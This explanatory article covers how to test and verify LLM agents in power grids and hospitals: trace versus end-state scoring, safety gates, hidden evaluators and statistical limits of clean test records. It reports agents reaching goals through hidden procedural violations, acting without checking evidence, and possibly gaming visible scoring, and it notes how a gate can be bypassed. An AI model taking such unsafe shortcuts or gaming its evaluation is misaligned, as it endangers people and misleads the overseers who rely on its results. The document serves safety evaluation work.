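# Testing and proving the safety of LLM agent workflows in safety-critical settings

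## How an LLM agent can reach a safe result by an unsafe step

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that acts on its output. The model writes a request, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Companies use agents to write code, issue refunds and update records. In electric power, agents already run planning studies by calling established solvers, and *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes a move from analysis towards recommendations for operating the grid.

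A setting is safety-critical when a wrong action can injure people or wreck equipment, as in a power grid, a chemical plant, a hospital or a vehicle. To gain confidence in an agent in such a setting, engineers can test it for failures on many cases, or they can prove a statement about part of the system, usually the ordinary software around the model. Both methods require them to define failure first, which is harder than it looks because an agent can finish its task correctly and still do something dangerous along the way.

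### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, or a final message, which ends the cycle. After a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times for one user request.

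Each tool has a schema that lists its parameters. Codex's shell tool, for example, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, and requires only the command. A grid agent might have a tool `open_line` that takes the name of a line. The model only proposes the call, and a separate program receives it and operates the circuit breaker. Another component, called a gate, can therefore block the action before the program carries it out.

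Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code directs the model, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. The two are easy to combine, since fixed code can determine which tools are available and which calls need approval while the model chooses the calls.

A plan is the sequence of actions that the agent intends to take. Codex has a tool that records a plan but executes none of its steps. The software queries the model again after every result, so the model can depart from its plan at any round, and approving the plan does not mean approving the actions that follow. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's actions, their arguments and their results. For a physical system, this record may have too little detail. For example, the entry "open line A: success" does not include line loadings. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) defines a trace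 more fully, as a sequence of states, actions and resulting events.

### Three lines with a 100 MW limit

Suppose three identical transmission lines, A, B and C, run in parallel between the same two points and together carry 240 megawatts (MW). They share the flow equally, so each carries 80 MW. Each has a hard limit of 100 MW, which is a simplification because operators often allow a real line to carry more for a short time. An agent must take line A out of service and reduce the total flow to 190 MW. It has one tool that opens (disconnects) a line and another that sets the total flow.

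| Moment | Open-first plan | Cut-first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 MW on three lines: 80 MW each | 240 MW on three lines: 80 MW each |
| After one action | 240 MW on two lines: **120 MW each** | 190 MW on three lines: about 63 MW each |
| After both actions | 190 MW on two lines: 95 MW each | 190 MW on two lines: 95 MW each |

Both plans consist of the same two tool calls with the same arguments, and both end in the same state, with every line under its limit, so a check of the end state passes both. But the plan that opens line A first loads lines B and C to 120% of their limit until the cut takes effect. B and C can carry at most 200 MW together, so line A may open only once the total flow is 200 MW or less.

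Overloads of this size are realistic. In *GridMind* (2025), an agent system for power-system analysis, removing one line from a standard 118-bus test grid pushes two other lines to 118% and 121% of their capacity.

A brief overload matters because it can spread. The simulation in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) disconnects each overloaded line with a probability that depends on its relative flow. If line B trips this way, line C takes all 240 MW. If we assume, for illustration, that each line has an independent 10% chance of tripping, both lines hold in 81% of runs. An end-state check would pass those runs, although the overload happened in all of them. *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) trains an agent to disconnect lines to stop a cascade, but in its model even these protective disconnections redistribute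 the flow and may cause further failures.

Published agent loops follow the same order as the open-first plan. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) shows one called GridDebugAgent, which disconnects a line, computes the power flow and finds two points in the network at 1.07 and 1.09 times nominal voltage, above the limit of 1.05. It then lowers the generator settings and confirms that no violations remain. This is a sensible way to study an outage in a simulator, but on a live grid the same calls would have left the voltage too high until the agent lowered the generator settings.

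Swapping the order of the steps fixes the three-line plan, but it doesn't work for some tasks. In *SENTINEL* (2025), a household robot follows a plan that looks safe as written, but it has a collision when it opens an overhead cabinet while holding a wine bottle. If it had opened the cabinet first, the door might have blocked its way to the bottle.

### What scoring by the end state misses

Evidence on how often agents succeed by improper steps comes mostly from office and customer-service software. τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated airline and retail tasks, counts a run as successful if the final database matches a target. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) splits this success rate in two. The safe success rate is the share of runs that reach the target without violating procedure. The unsafe success rate is the share that reach it with a violation, such as changing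 an order before verifying the customer's identity. The open-first plan would count towards the unsafe rate.

A large share of an agent's successes can involve unsafe steps. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that 27–78% of the τ-bench successes of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 contained hidden violations. That range should be discounted here because it includes false statements to the customer as well as wrongful actions, and because GPT-5, one of the models tested, was the judge.

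Newer models are not consistently safe either, though this evidence comes from a different benchmark with a different measure. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 110 ordinary workplace requests, and counted an attempt as unsafe if it contained a single harmful action, whatever the agent completed afterwards. GPT-6 Astra took no unsafe action in any of its five attempts on 72.7% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 managed this on 37.3% of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on only 9.1%. The benchmark was built from tasks chosen because they drew an unsafe action from GPT-5.6 Sol in two runs out of three, so these results don't show how often the models fail in everyday work.

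Checking the whole trace helps only if the check is strict. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked tool calls and service logs against fixed rules about forbidden actions. A language model judge given the transcript missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the fixed rules caught.

An agent can also take the right action without first checking that it is right. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that successfully refunds the correct amount for a duplicate charge but never checked that the charge was a duplicate. On the paper's benchmark, which includes infrastructure and healthcare operations, Claude Opus 5 in its own software harness correctly judged whether to allow, block or defer 97.7% of fixed proposals. When it had to gather the evidence itself and then take exactly one correct action, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases.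 Some of the failures were harmless because the agent stopped too early and did nothing. In the three-line example, an agent would make the same mistake if it ordered the cut to 190 MW and opened A without reading the flow. Every state is safe if the cut has already taken effect, but B and C may go over their limit if the generators are still ramping down.

### Well formed, feasible, safe and useful

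A tool call is well formed if the tool exists and the arguments fit its schema. A call to `open_line` without a line name is malformed, and ordinary software catches the error.

A call is feasible if it passes a check, made for the particular case, that the system can execute it within the stated constraints. The result depends on what the check covers. For example, "open A" passes at any flow if the check covers only whether the breaker responds, but fails at 240 MW if the check computes line loadings.

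An action is safe if it brings about no forbidden state in the real system, whether or not it passes a check. Suppose the flow meter is stuck at 190 MW while 240 MW is flowing. A check calculates that opening A would put 95 MW on each of lines B and C, so it passes the action. B and C actually go to 120 MW each, so the action was feasible but unsafe. A check with a wide margin can also make the opposite error and reject an action that would have done no harm. Whether an action is safe depends on the state of the system too, so opening A is safe at 190 MW but unsafe at 240 MW.

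Some of the information that safety depends on also arrives late. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates three concerns: compliance with policy, which can be judged from the instructions alone, the validity of the action in the current environment, and physical behaviour during execution. In its example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. The plan may comply with every rule, but one room may turn out to be closed for a clinical procedure.

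Finally, an action is useful if it advances the task. Cutting the flow to 190 MW and stopping there is safe but leaves the task unfinished, because line A is still in service. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for household robots, scores these properties separately. It first discards action sequences that the robot cannot execute, then labels a run safe if it violated no constraint and successful if it did what the user intended. An agent that rejects every task can score well on safety but badly on effectiveness.

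### "Never" and "eventually"

Computer scientists distinguish precisely between avoiding harm and getting the job done. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops simply repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property rules out some bad thing. Formally, if a run violates the property, it does so at an identifiable point after finitely many states, and no continuation from that point can satisfy the property. *Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the example of a voltage that never exceeds a fixed value.

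"No line ever carries more than 100 MW" is a safety property. The open-first plan violates it at its second state, and the later cut to 190 MW does not undo the violation.

A goal, technically called a liveness property, requires something good to happen eventually. An example is "line A is eventually out of service." No finite trace can refute a liveness property, because every finite trace can be extended to one that satisfies it. With a deadline, as in "line A is out of service by noon," the goal is formally a safety property, because a finite trace up to noon shows whether it failed.

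Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the three-line task, the safety property is "never above 100 MW" and the liveness property is "eventually A out of service, with 190 MW flowing". An end-state check tests whether the agent reached the goal, but it tests the 100 MW limit only at the end.

To prove safety, one shows that a condition, called an invariant, holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. This can be done one step at a time, without predicting what the model will do later. To prove that the agent reaches a goal, one must show that the run makes progress and cannot stall forever, which is much harder when a language model chooses the steps.

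Safety alone is easy to achieve, however, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. For a power grid, this holds only if the conditions around the system also stay the same. Useful measures therefore combine safety with task completion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, takes as its main measure the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies the safety property. *AgentBoundary* (2026) applies the same idea to single steps and defines a safe next action as one that avoids the forbidden states and still leaves a path to completion.

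### Three strengths of guarantee

Moon and Varshney distinguish three strengths that a claim such as "the agent will not overload a line" can have.

An empirical guarantee covers only the cases that somebody ran. If the agent handles 500 simulated outages without overloading a line, it may still use the open-first order in the next one. Because models usually sample their output at random, the agent may also act differently when an old case is repeated.

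A distributional guarantee bounds the failure rate under a stated distribution of cases. For example, the probability of an overload might be at most 1 in 1,000 for outage requests drawn from last year's mix. Deriving such a bound from a clean test record requires statistics and some assumptions about how the cases were drawn. The bound still allows an average of ten overloads per 10,000 requests, and it no longer applies if the mix of requests changes. Bensalem and colleagues use the word "guarantee" for a bound on probability, so readers should check which kind of guarantee a writer means.

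A universal guarantee covers every value the model can emit. Here, it means that the software between the model and the breaker never sends a command that would put a line above 100 MW, whatever tool call it receives. The proof replaces the model with a stand-in that may return any action of the permitted type, so the proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained or how it chooses actions.

Moon and Varshney present these as a ladder, with each strength covering all the scenarios of the one below. This ordering holds for a single property, but in practice the claims tend to address different questions: whether the agent failed on these cases, how often it will fail on similar work, and whether a certain failure can get through this interface at all. A universal guarantee extends only to properties that software can check from the action and the recorded state. It cannot establish that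 the agent told the operator the truth about why line A had to be taken out of service, and even a gate that blocked every call, leaving the task undone, would satisfy it. Test statistics can cover whether the explanation was honest and whether the task was completed. An engineer may well want a proof for the 100 MW limit and measured failure rates for the rest.

Even the universal guarantee depends on assumptions. Moon and Varshney require every external effect to pass through the verified interface. They also list a trusted base of things that must be correct for the proof to hold in the deployed system, including the written policy, the match between modelled events and real effects, and the proof tool itself. A maintenance script with its own connection to the breakers would bypass the gate. If someone had entered the limit as 130 MW, the proof would still succeed and the gate would approve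 the open-first plan. Xia notes that a gate can determine whether an action is safe only if its information about the grid is correct. If the flow meter were stuck at 190 MW, the software would behave exactly as proved while B and C carried 120 MW.

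## Testing whether proposed actions are feasible

To test feasibility, a team checks an action the agent has proposed, or a complete run, against a particular case. It makes sense to start with checks that need only the text of the tool call, because they take little effort. Later checks need a model of the physical system, an environment the agent can act in, and a record of everything the agent did.

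### Schema and range checks

A schema check confirms that a tool call is well formed. A range check adds numeric bounds, such as a total flow between 0 and 300 MW. Software can also enforce the schema while the model is writing, by blocking any text that would break the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on a benchmark that compares each tool call with the expected function and arguments. For Llama and Mistral models, which already produced valid calls every time, enforcing the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

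A range check catches a flow of minus 50 MW. But the schema and range checks both accept the two calls of the open-first plan in either order, because the text of `open_line A` is the same however much power is flowing. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) found that a schema and range check stopped none of 421 unsafe grid commands, all of which were deliberately well formed.

A wrong value that fits the schema can make a whole run fail. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that put one wrong but schema-valid argument into an agent's first tool call. Of 516 runs that had been correct without the change, 286 (55%) failed with it, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the right value.

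Some teams add a second language model that checks whether the arguments in a tool call make sense. In *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for tool calls, a helper model looks for errors such as a company name where the tool expects a stock ticker. The schema rules caught every formatting error, but the helper model caught only 60–70% of the errors in meaning.

### Running the action through a solver

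A power-flow solver computes the flow on each line of a grid from the grid's connections, generation and demand. To test a proposed action, software copies the current state, applies the action to the copy, runs the solver and compares the result with the grid's limits.

Anyone can calculate by hand how power redistributes over three identical lines, but a real network has many unequal paths, and language models often produce plausible figures that are physically impossible. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* therefore proposes a "solver-grounded" rule, under which the system reports a number only if a trusted tool computed it and it passed an explicit check. In the tutorial's test on scheduling electric-vehicle charging, a model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as an agent that called an optimiser. Correct numbers don't ensure a good repair. GridDebugAgent,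 which tries to fix overloads and voltage problems after an outage, cut the total violations by 52% but fully repaired only 17 of 39 cases.

The check has to compare the flows with their limits as well as confirm that the solver converges. A solver converges when it finds flows and voltages that are consistent with each other, and 120 MW on each of two lines is consistent. A check that tests only for convergence will therefore pass the open-first plan.

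Even then, a solver check can pass a dangerous action if the model leaves out what makes it dangerous. Suppose the flow is already down to 190 MW and the agent opens line B instead of line A. Lines A and C then carry 95 MW each, so every limit holds. But a maintenance crew may be on its way to work on line A, which is still live.

### Sandboxes and rollback

A sandbox is a copy of the environment in which the agent can act without real consequences. Rollback restores an earlier state of the copy after a failed attempt. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) combines both in a system that fixes overloads, voltage problems and disconnected sections in a power grid. A language model plans a sequence of actions, such as switching lines, placing batteries and cutting demand. Other components then execute and check the plan on a simulated copy of the grid.

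Before each action, Grid-Agent checks that the call is syntactically correct and won't make the solver fail immediately. After the plan runs, a validator checks that the original violations are gone and that no new ones have appeared elsewhere. If the plan made the grid worse or failed to improve it, the system restores the copy and plans again. The paper concludes that these layers provide "essential safety guarantees" for deployment in a mission-critical environment.

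That overstates what the mechanism does. The check before execution tests for convergence, so it would pass `open_line A` at 240 MW. The published pseudocode looks for violations after every action, but it uses the result only to stop early once none remain. Given the open-first plan, it would find B and C overloaded at 120 MW, continue to the cut, find no violations and finish. The validator would then approve the plan, and executing the same list on the live grid would overload both lines. A stricter version could use the analysis it already runs to reject any plan that creates or worsens a violation at any step.

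The pseudocode also returns the network after a fixed number of rounds, even if violations remain. Rollback protects only the copy. On a real grid, closing line A again doesn't undo a cascade that began while the line was open.

Grid-Agent does check the simulated end state, with no risk to the real grid during planning. By that standard, four of the six language models that Zhang and colleagues tried resolved every violation in all scenarios, while the two smallest succeeded in 63% and 44%. The paper names seven scenarios, so this is an empirical result on a small set of cases. Its introduction is more cautious than the phrase about guarantees, and describes the system as an exploration rather than a production-ready solution.

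A sandbox is also less useful the less it resembles the real environment. MedAgentBench, a widely used benchmark of 300 physician-written tasks, has agents read a simulated patient record and order tests and drugs. When an agent submits an order, the benchmark checks that software can parse it and reports success, but never sends it to the record server. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sent agents' orders from the benchmark to the server. Some used an address that the server rejects, although the benchmark had reported that they succeeded. *PhysicianBench* (2026) prevents a different problem, one task's orders affecting the next, by starting a fresh record server for each task.

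The passage of time is harder to reproduce. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) simulates an emergency department in which a patient's condition doesn't change between the agent's actions. An agent that spends twenty steps reading notes while a patient has sepsis does the simulated patient no harm, so the sandbox can't reveal dangerous delays.

### Hidden evaluators

An agent that can see how a test scores it may score well without doing the work. A hidden evaluator prevents this by recomputing the answer after the agent submits, using information the agent never had. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti et al., 2026) uses such an evaluator for grid security studies, in which engineers identify equipment failures the grid could not withstand.

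The agent gets the grid data, a set of tools and a limited number of simulations. It submits a diagnosis and can add a plan to reduce the danger, while the software logs every tool call. The evaluator then recomputes the physics and checks whether the log supports the agent's claims. The benchmark focuses particularly on "false-safe" conclusions, in which an agent calls a dangerous situation safe, or omits it, without a calculation to support this.

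In the pilot, agents looked for the worst double outages on a standard test grid with 39 connection points. The grid has 46 lines and other branches that can fail, which gives 1,035 pairs. Each agent could simulate 80 pairs and submit 20, and the evaluator compared the submitted pairs with the true worst 20. Mylonas and colleagues ran eight variants with different demand and generation. The loading screen in the table is a simple script that ranks pairs by how heavily loaded the two branches were before the outage.

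| Agent | Pairs simulated | Share of worst 20 simulated | Share of worst 20 submitted with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading screen | 80 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Command-R | 19 | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The best language model found about six of the worst 20 pairs, while the script found about ten. GPT-5.5 was also much less consistent across the variants. Command-R simulated some severe cases but submitted a report in only one of eight variants. A test of its engineering knowledge would have missed this failure.

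The pilot tests how well agents search for danger much more than how safe their actions are. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger, although they had a tool for adjusting generation. A scripted agent that used the tool lowered the violation score by 7.7%.

The false-safe rate is the share of dangerous pairs missing from the agent's evidence-backed submission. The pilot counts 52 pairs as dangerous but allows only 20 in the submission, so even a perfect agent would leave out 32 and have a false-safe rate of 62%. The rate is useful for ranking agents under these settings, but it isn't the probability that an agent overlooks danger.

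The evaluator's physics can still be wrong even when the answers are hidden. In the pilot, both the agent's simulation tool and the evaluator use a simplified model that leaves out voltage limits, so both would miss an outage that collapses the voltage without overloading a line.

### Gates that a good score cannot offset

Combining the results of several checks with a weighted average, the obvious method, lets an agent make up for a dangerous action with a good explanation. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas et al., 2026) proposes a different rule for systems that advise the operators of industrial plants. The agent's advice becomes a structured record of the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and the fallback, and this record must pass five gates. The last column of the table applies the gates to the three-line example.

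| Gate | What it checks | How a proposal to open line A could fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and valid | It doesn't name the line |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent | The flow reading is an hour old |
| T2 | The record addresses the relevant hazard, or passes the decision upward | It doesn't mention the load on B and C |
| T3 | Authority, procedure and preconditions allow the action | The agent may only advise |
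| T4 | The physical consequences stay acceptable over a set period | B and C go to 120 MW |

Only proposals that pass all the gates (T0–T4) receive a weighted overall score, which includes a mark for usefulness. A proposal that fails any gate gets no overall score rather than a zero, because a zero would place it on the same scale as acceptable proposals.

Under the published weights, physical consequences count for 30% of the score. Without the gates, an action with full marks on everything else and zero for its consequences would score 0.70 and beat a safe action that scored 0.60 on every part. Good evidence and a clear explanation don't lower the current in line B, so they shouldn't make up for a zero on physical consequences.

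The gates also assess the action separately from the diagnosis. Suppose a chemical reactor that produces heat loses its cooling, and the agent identifies the fault correctly. It may still recommend a step that breaks procedure, relies on a suspect flow meter or comes too late to keep the reactor within a safety limit. The agent would still get full marks on a benchmark that grades only the diagnosis. Conversely, an agent that is unsure of the cause may rightly advise the operator to hold, check a sensor or call a supervisor. Misra and colleagues count these as valid actions, and in one of their distillation-column cases the agent must escalate because it lacks the authority to act.

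ADMITBench has published no results for language models yet, and both of its plant profiles come from the same project. HealthCraft gives some idea of how such a rule affects scores. Its 195 tasks have 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, of which 515 are safety-critical, and a run that fails any safety-critical criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one in 27.5% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%. On tasks with long workflows, the two models often met about half of the criteria, but an average would not show that they met all of them in only 1.0% and 0% of runs, respectively.

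### Scoring the whole trace

To score a whole trace, an evaluator replays the agent's calls in a simulator and compares the highest line loading after each call with the 100 MW limit. The open-first plan fails at its first action, although it would pass if only the end state were scored. The cut-first plan passes under either method.

Checking once per call may still be too coarse. Suppose the generators reduce the flow by 10 MW a minute, and the agent opens line A two minutes after ordering the cut. The flow is then 220 MW, which puts 110 MW on each remaining line. A simulator that assumes each action takes full effect before the next would miss the overload. The evaluator has to simulate the minutes in between, which would show that line A can open safely only after four minutes.

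*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured the same blind spot in medical orders. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench tasks and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. In 38 copies, Ghafouri deleted the agent's lookup of a lab result before an order that depended on it, but left the order and the final answer unchanged.

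Three kinds of evaluator then tested for the errors: the benchmark's grader, which compares answers and orders with reference solutions; a program that checks each step against fixed rules; and six language models acting as judges. The judges' column shows how often a majority of them detected the error when given the full trace.

| Error | Cases | Benchmark grader | Step rules | Majority of judges |
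|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported patient value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader passed every run with a skipped check. The step rules caught all of these runs, as expected, because one of the rules requires that check. They missed every wrong code because they had no rule for it. Together, the step rules and the judges caught 97% of the errors without the reference answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient.

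The judges needed the trace too. With only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs as unsafe and couldn't distinguish them from faulty runs with the same answer. With the full trace, they flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often than the correct originals. False alarms remain a problem when errors are rare. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

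Ghafouri inserted these errors deliberately, so the detection rates don't measure how often agents make them. The step rules flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 unaltered runs that the grader accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that justified the decision.

Language model judges can also misread a trace. When Dent replaced the judge with fixed rules for 44 of HealthCraft's criteria, the rules and the judge gave different results 63 times. In 46 of those cases, the judge had credited the agent with a tool call that did not appear in the log. Fixed rules are better for scoring criteria that can be decided from the log.

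The scoring method can change which model a team picks. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, Cao and colleagues found that Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% when they scored runs on end states. Once they disqualified runs with violations, Kimi-K2-Thinking led by 27% to 16%.

### Why test the real agent

Running the model with its actual tools and data can expose failures that arise from the combination, including ones no written rule covers because nobody had thought of them. For example, a review of the model's clinical knowledge would not have found the medical orders sent to an address that the server rejects. Somebody had to run the agent and try its orders on a real server to find them.

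HealthCraft's early versions contained six software bugs, including tools whose published descriptions didn't match the inputs they accepted. GPT-5.4 followed the descriptions literally and failed, while Claude adapted to the error messages. After Dent fixed the bugs, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.26 to 0.55 and Claude's fell from 0.73 to 0.63. This is a reason to be cautious about trusting a benchmark, but it also supports testing, because a hospital's own tools may have similar faults, and how much they matter depends on the model using them.

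Tests can also reveal medical hazards. Most of HealthCraft's original tasks called for the agent to do something, so Dent added ten in which the right response was to hold back. In four of six runs, the models ordered an insulin infusion for a patient whose condition came from alcohol rather than diabetes. In two of six runs, they gave a clot-dissolving drug to a patient who could not speak because of low blood sugar. The 195 earlier tasks had revealed neither pattern. A team that finds such an error can write a rule against it and check that rule in every later run.

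Repeating a test matters as much as adding cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs. A small Llama model placed an order at least once in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28, the differences affected clinical content, such as the dose or the substance to be measured. In 22 of the 43, all five runs failed the benchmark, so the scores did not reflect the differences in the agent's behaviour. Larger models may be steadier, but a team can find out only by running the model it intends to use, and it needs statistics to determine how many clean runs are enough.

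## Working out what a clean test record shows

Suppose the grid agent completes 500 test runs and never overloads a line. This record makes high failure rates implausible, and we can calculate how high with simple arithmetic. It doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs would produce the same record more often than not.

### The 3/n bound

Let p be the probability that a run contains an unsafe action. If p is the same in every run and the runs are independent, n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

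(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is above 30 or so. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

For 500 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe runs is 0.6%, because an agent with a higher rate would pass all 500 less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.6%, which would also depend on what the team knew before testing. An agent that runs 20 times a day completes 7,300 runs a year, so a rate of 0.6% would mean about 44 unsafe runs a year. The true rate may be far lower, but 500 clean runs aren't enough to show that it is.

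| Unsafe rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 20 runs a day | Chance that an agent with this rate passes 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 4 years | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 41 years | 99.5% |

A clean record is strong evidence about common failures and very weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of this evidence by how far it should change someone's mind. Suppose a team thinks it equally likely that its agent fails in 1% of runs or in 0.5%. After 520 clean runs, the probability that the true rate is 1% falls from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 44%.

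If the agent fails during the test, the team needs more runs to support the same claim. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control software trained by trial and error, showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The team has to choose the number of runs in advance, because if it extends the test after each failure until the agent passes, its real confidence is below 90%.

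### From steps to runs

A small failure rate per step can become a much larger one per run. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a violation and the steps are independent, a run of 50 steps contains at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. At 20 runs a day, this averages roughly one unsafe run per day. If the steps aren't independent, the probability still can't exceed 50 × 0.1% = 5%, but it can be much lower if the violations are concentrated in a few runs.

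To keep the failure rate for a 50-step run below 0.1%, the failure rate per step has to be below about 0.002%. Showing that takes about 150,000 clean steps, or 3,000 runs of 50 steps, which is the same number of runs as in the table. Reporting steps instead of runs therefore makes a test record look larger but adds no evidence of safety.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Some industries require failure rates far below any in the table. For civil aircraft, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

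By the 3/n bound, showing a failure rate of at most one per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single copy. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It calculates that NASA, running 10,000 copies at once, would expect to wait 114 years to see one failure.

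Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion for an observer with no prior knowledge. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without one. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify even odds on the next thousand, but provide very little evidence about the next million.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause errors most often appear first and each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges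 that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 16 days. An agent that plans line outages is closer to this case than a flight computer. A language model takes longer than a tenth of a second to decide, but a team can run thousands of simulated cases in parallel, so 300,000 runs need not take 41 years. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5–15, so 300,000 runs would cost $1.5–4.5 million. A grid operator could afford that, but 3 billion runs would cost at least $15 billion. The simulator also has to be accurate enough that the rare failures it produces match those that would occur in operation.

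### Adding prior evidence

The classic argument considers only test results, but engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that safety claims are rarely certain, so engineers should also treat their confidence in a claim formally.

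Suppose experts are 99% confident that an agent fails in at most 1 in 100,000 runs. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the chance that the agent always fails, so the probability of failure on its first run is about 1%, a thousand times the rate the experts claimed. Tests are very good at ruling out an agent that fails so often. After 500 clean runs, the worst case becomes an agent that fails about once in 500 runs, and the probability of failure on the next run is at most about 1 in 57,000. Without the experts' judgement, the 500 runs could not rule out a rate of 1 in 200.

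The 99% is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes. Those projects would have to resemble the new one, and somebody would have to know that each had met its target. Few teams building agents have such a history. For the most extreme targets, confidence has to come almost entirely from prior belief. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million before testing starts.

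### Looking for failures deliberately

A team can also get more from each test by trying to make the agent fail. Kaur shows that the value of this depends on how well it separates dangerous agents from acceptable ones. Suppose testers can make 90% of dangerous agents overload a line, but only 10% of acceptable ones. If they try this on an agent and don't succeed, the odds that it is dangerous drop by a factor of nine. With ordinary test cases, it would take about 4,400 clean runs to shift the odds between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05% by the same factor.

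If the testers can break 85% of acceptable agents as well, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than that one. To find out how good the testers are, the team needs to try them on an agent it knows is faulty. It must also count each campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts, because the testers learn from each attempt before making the next.

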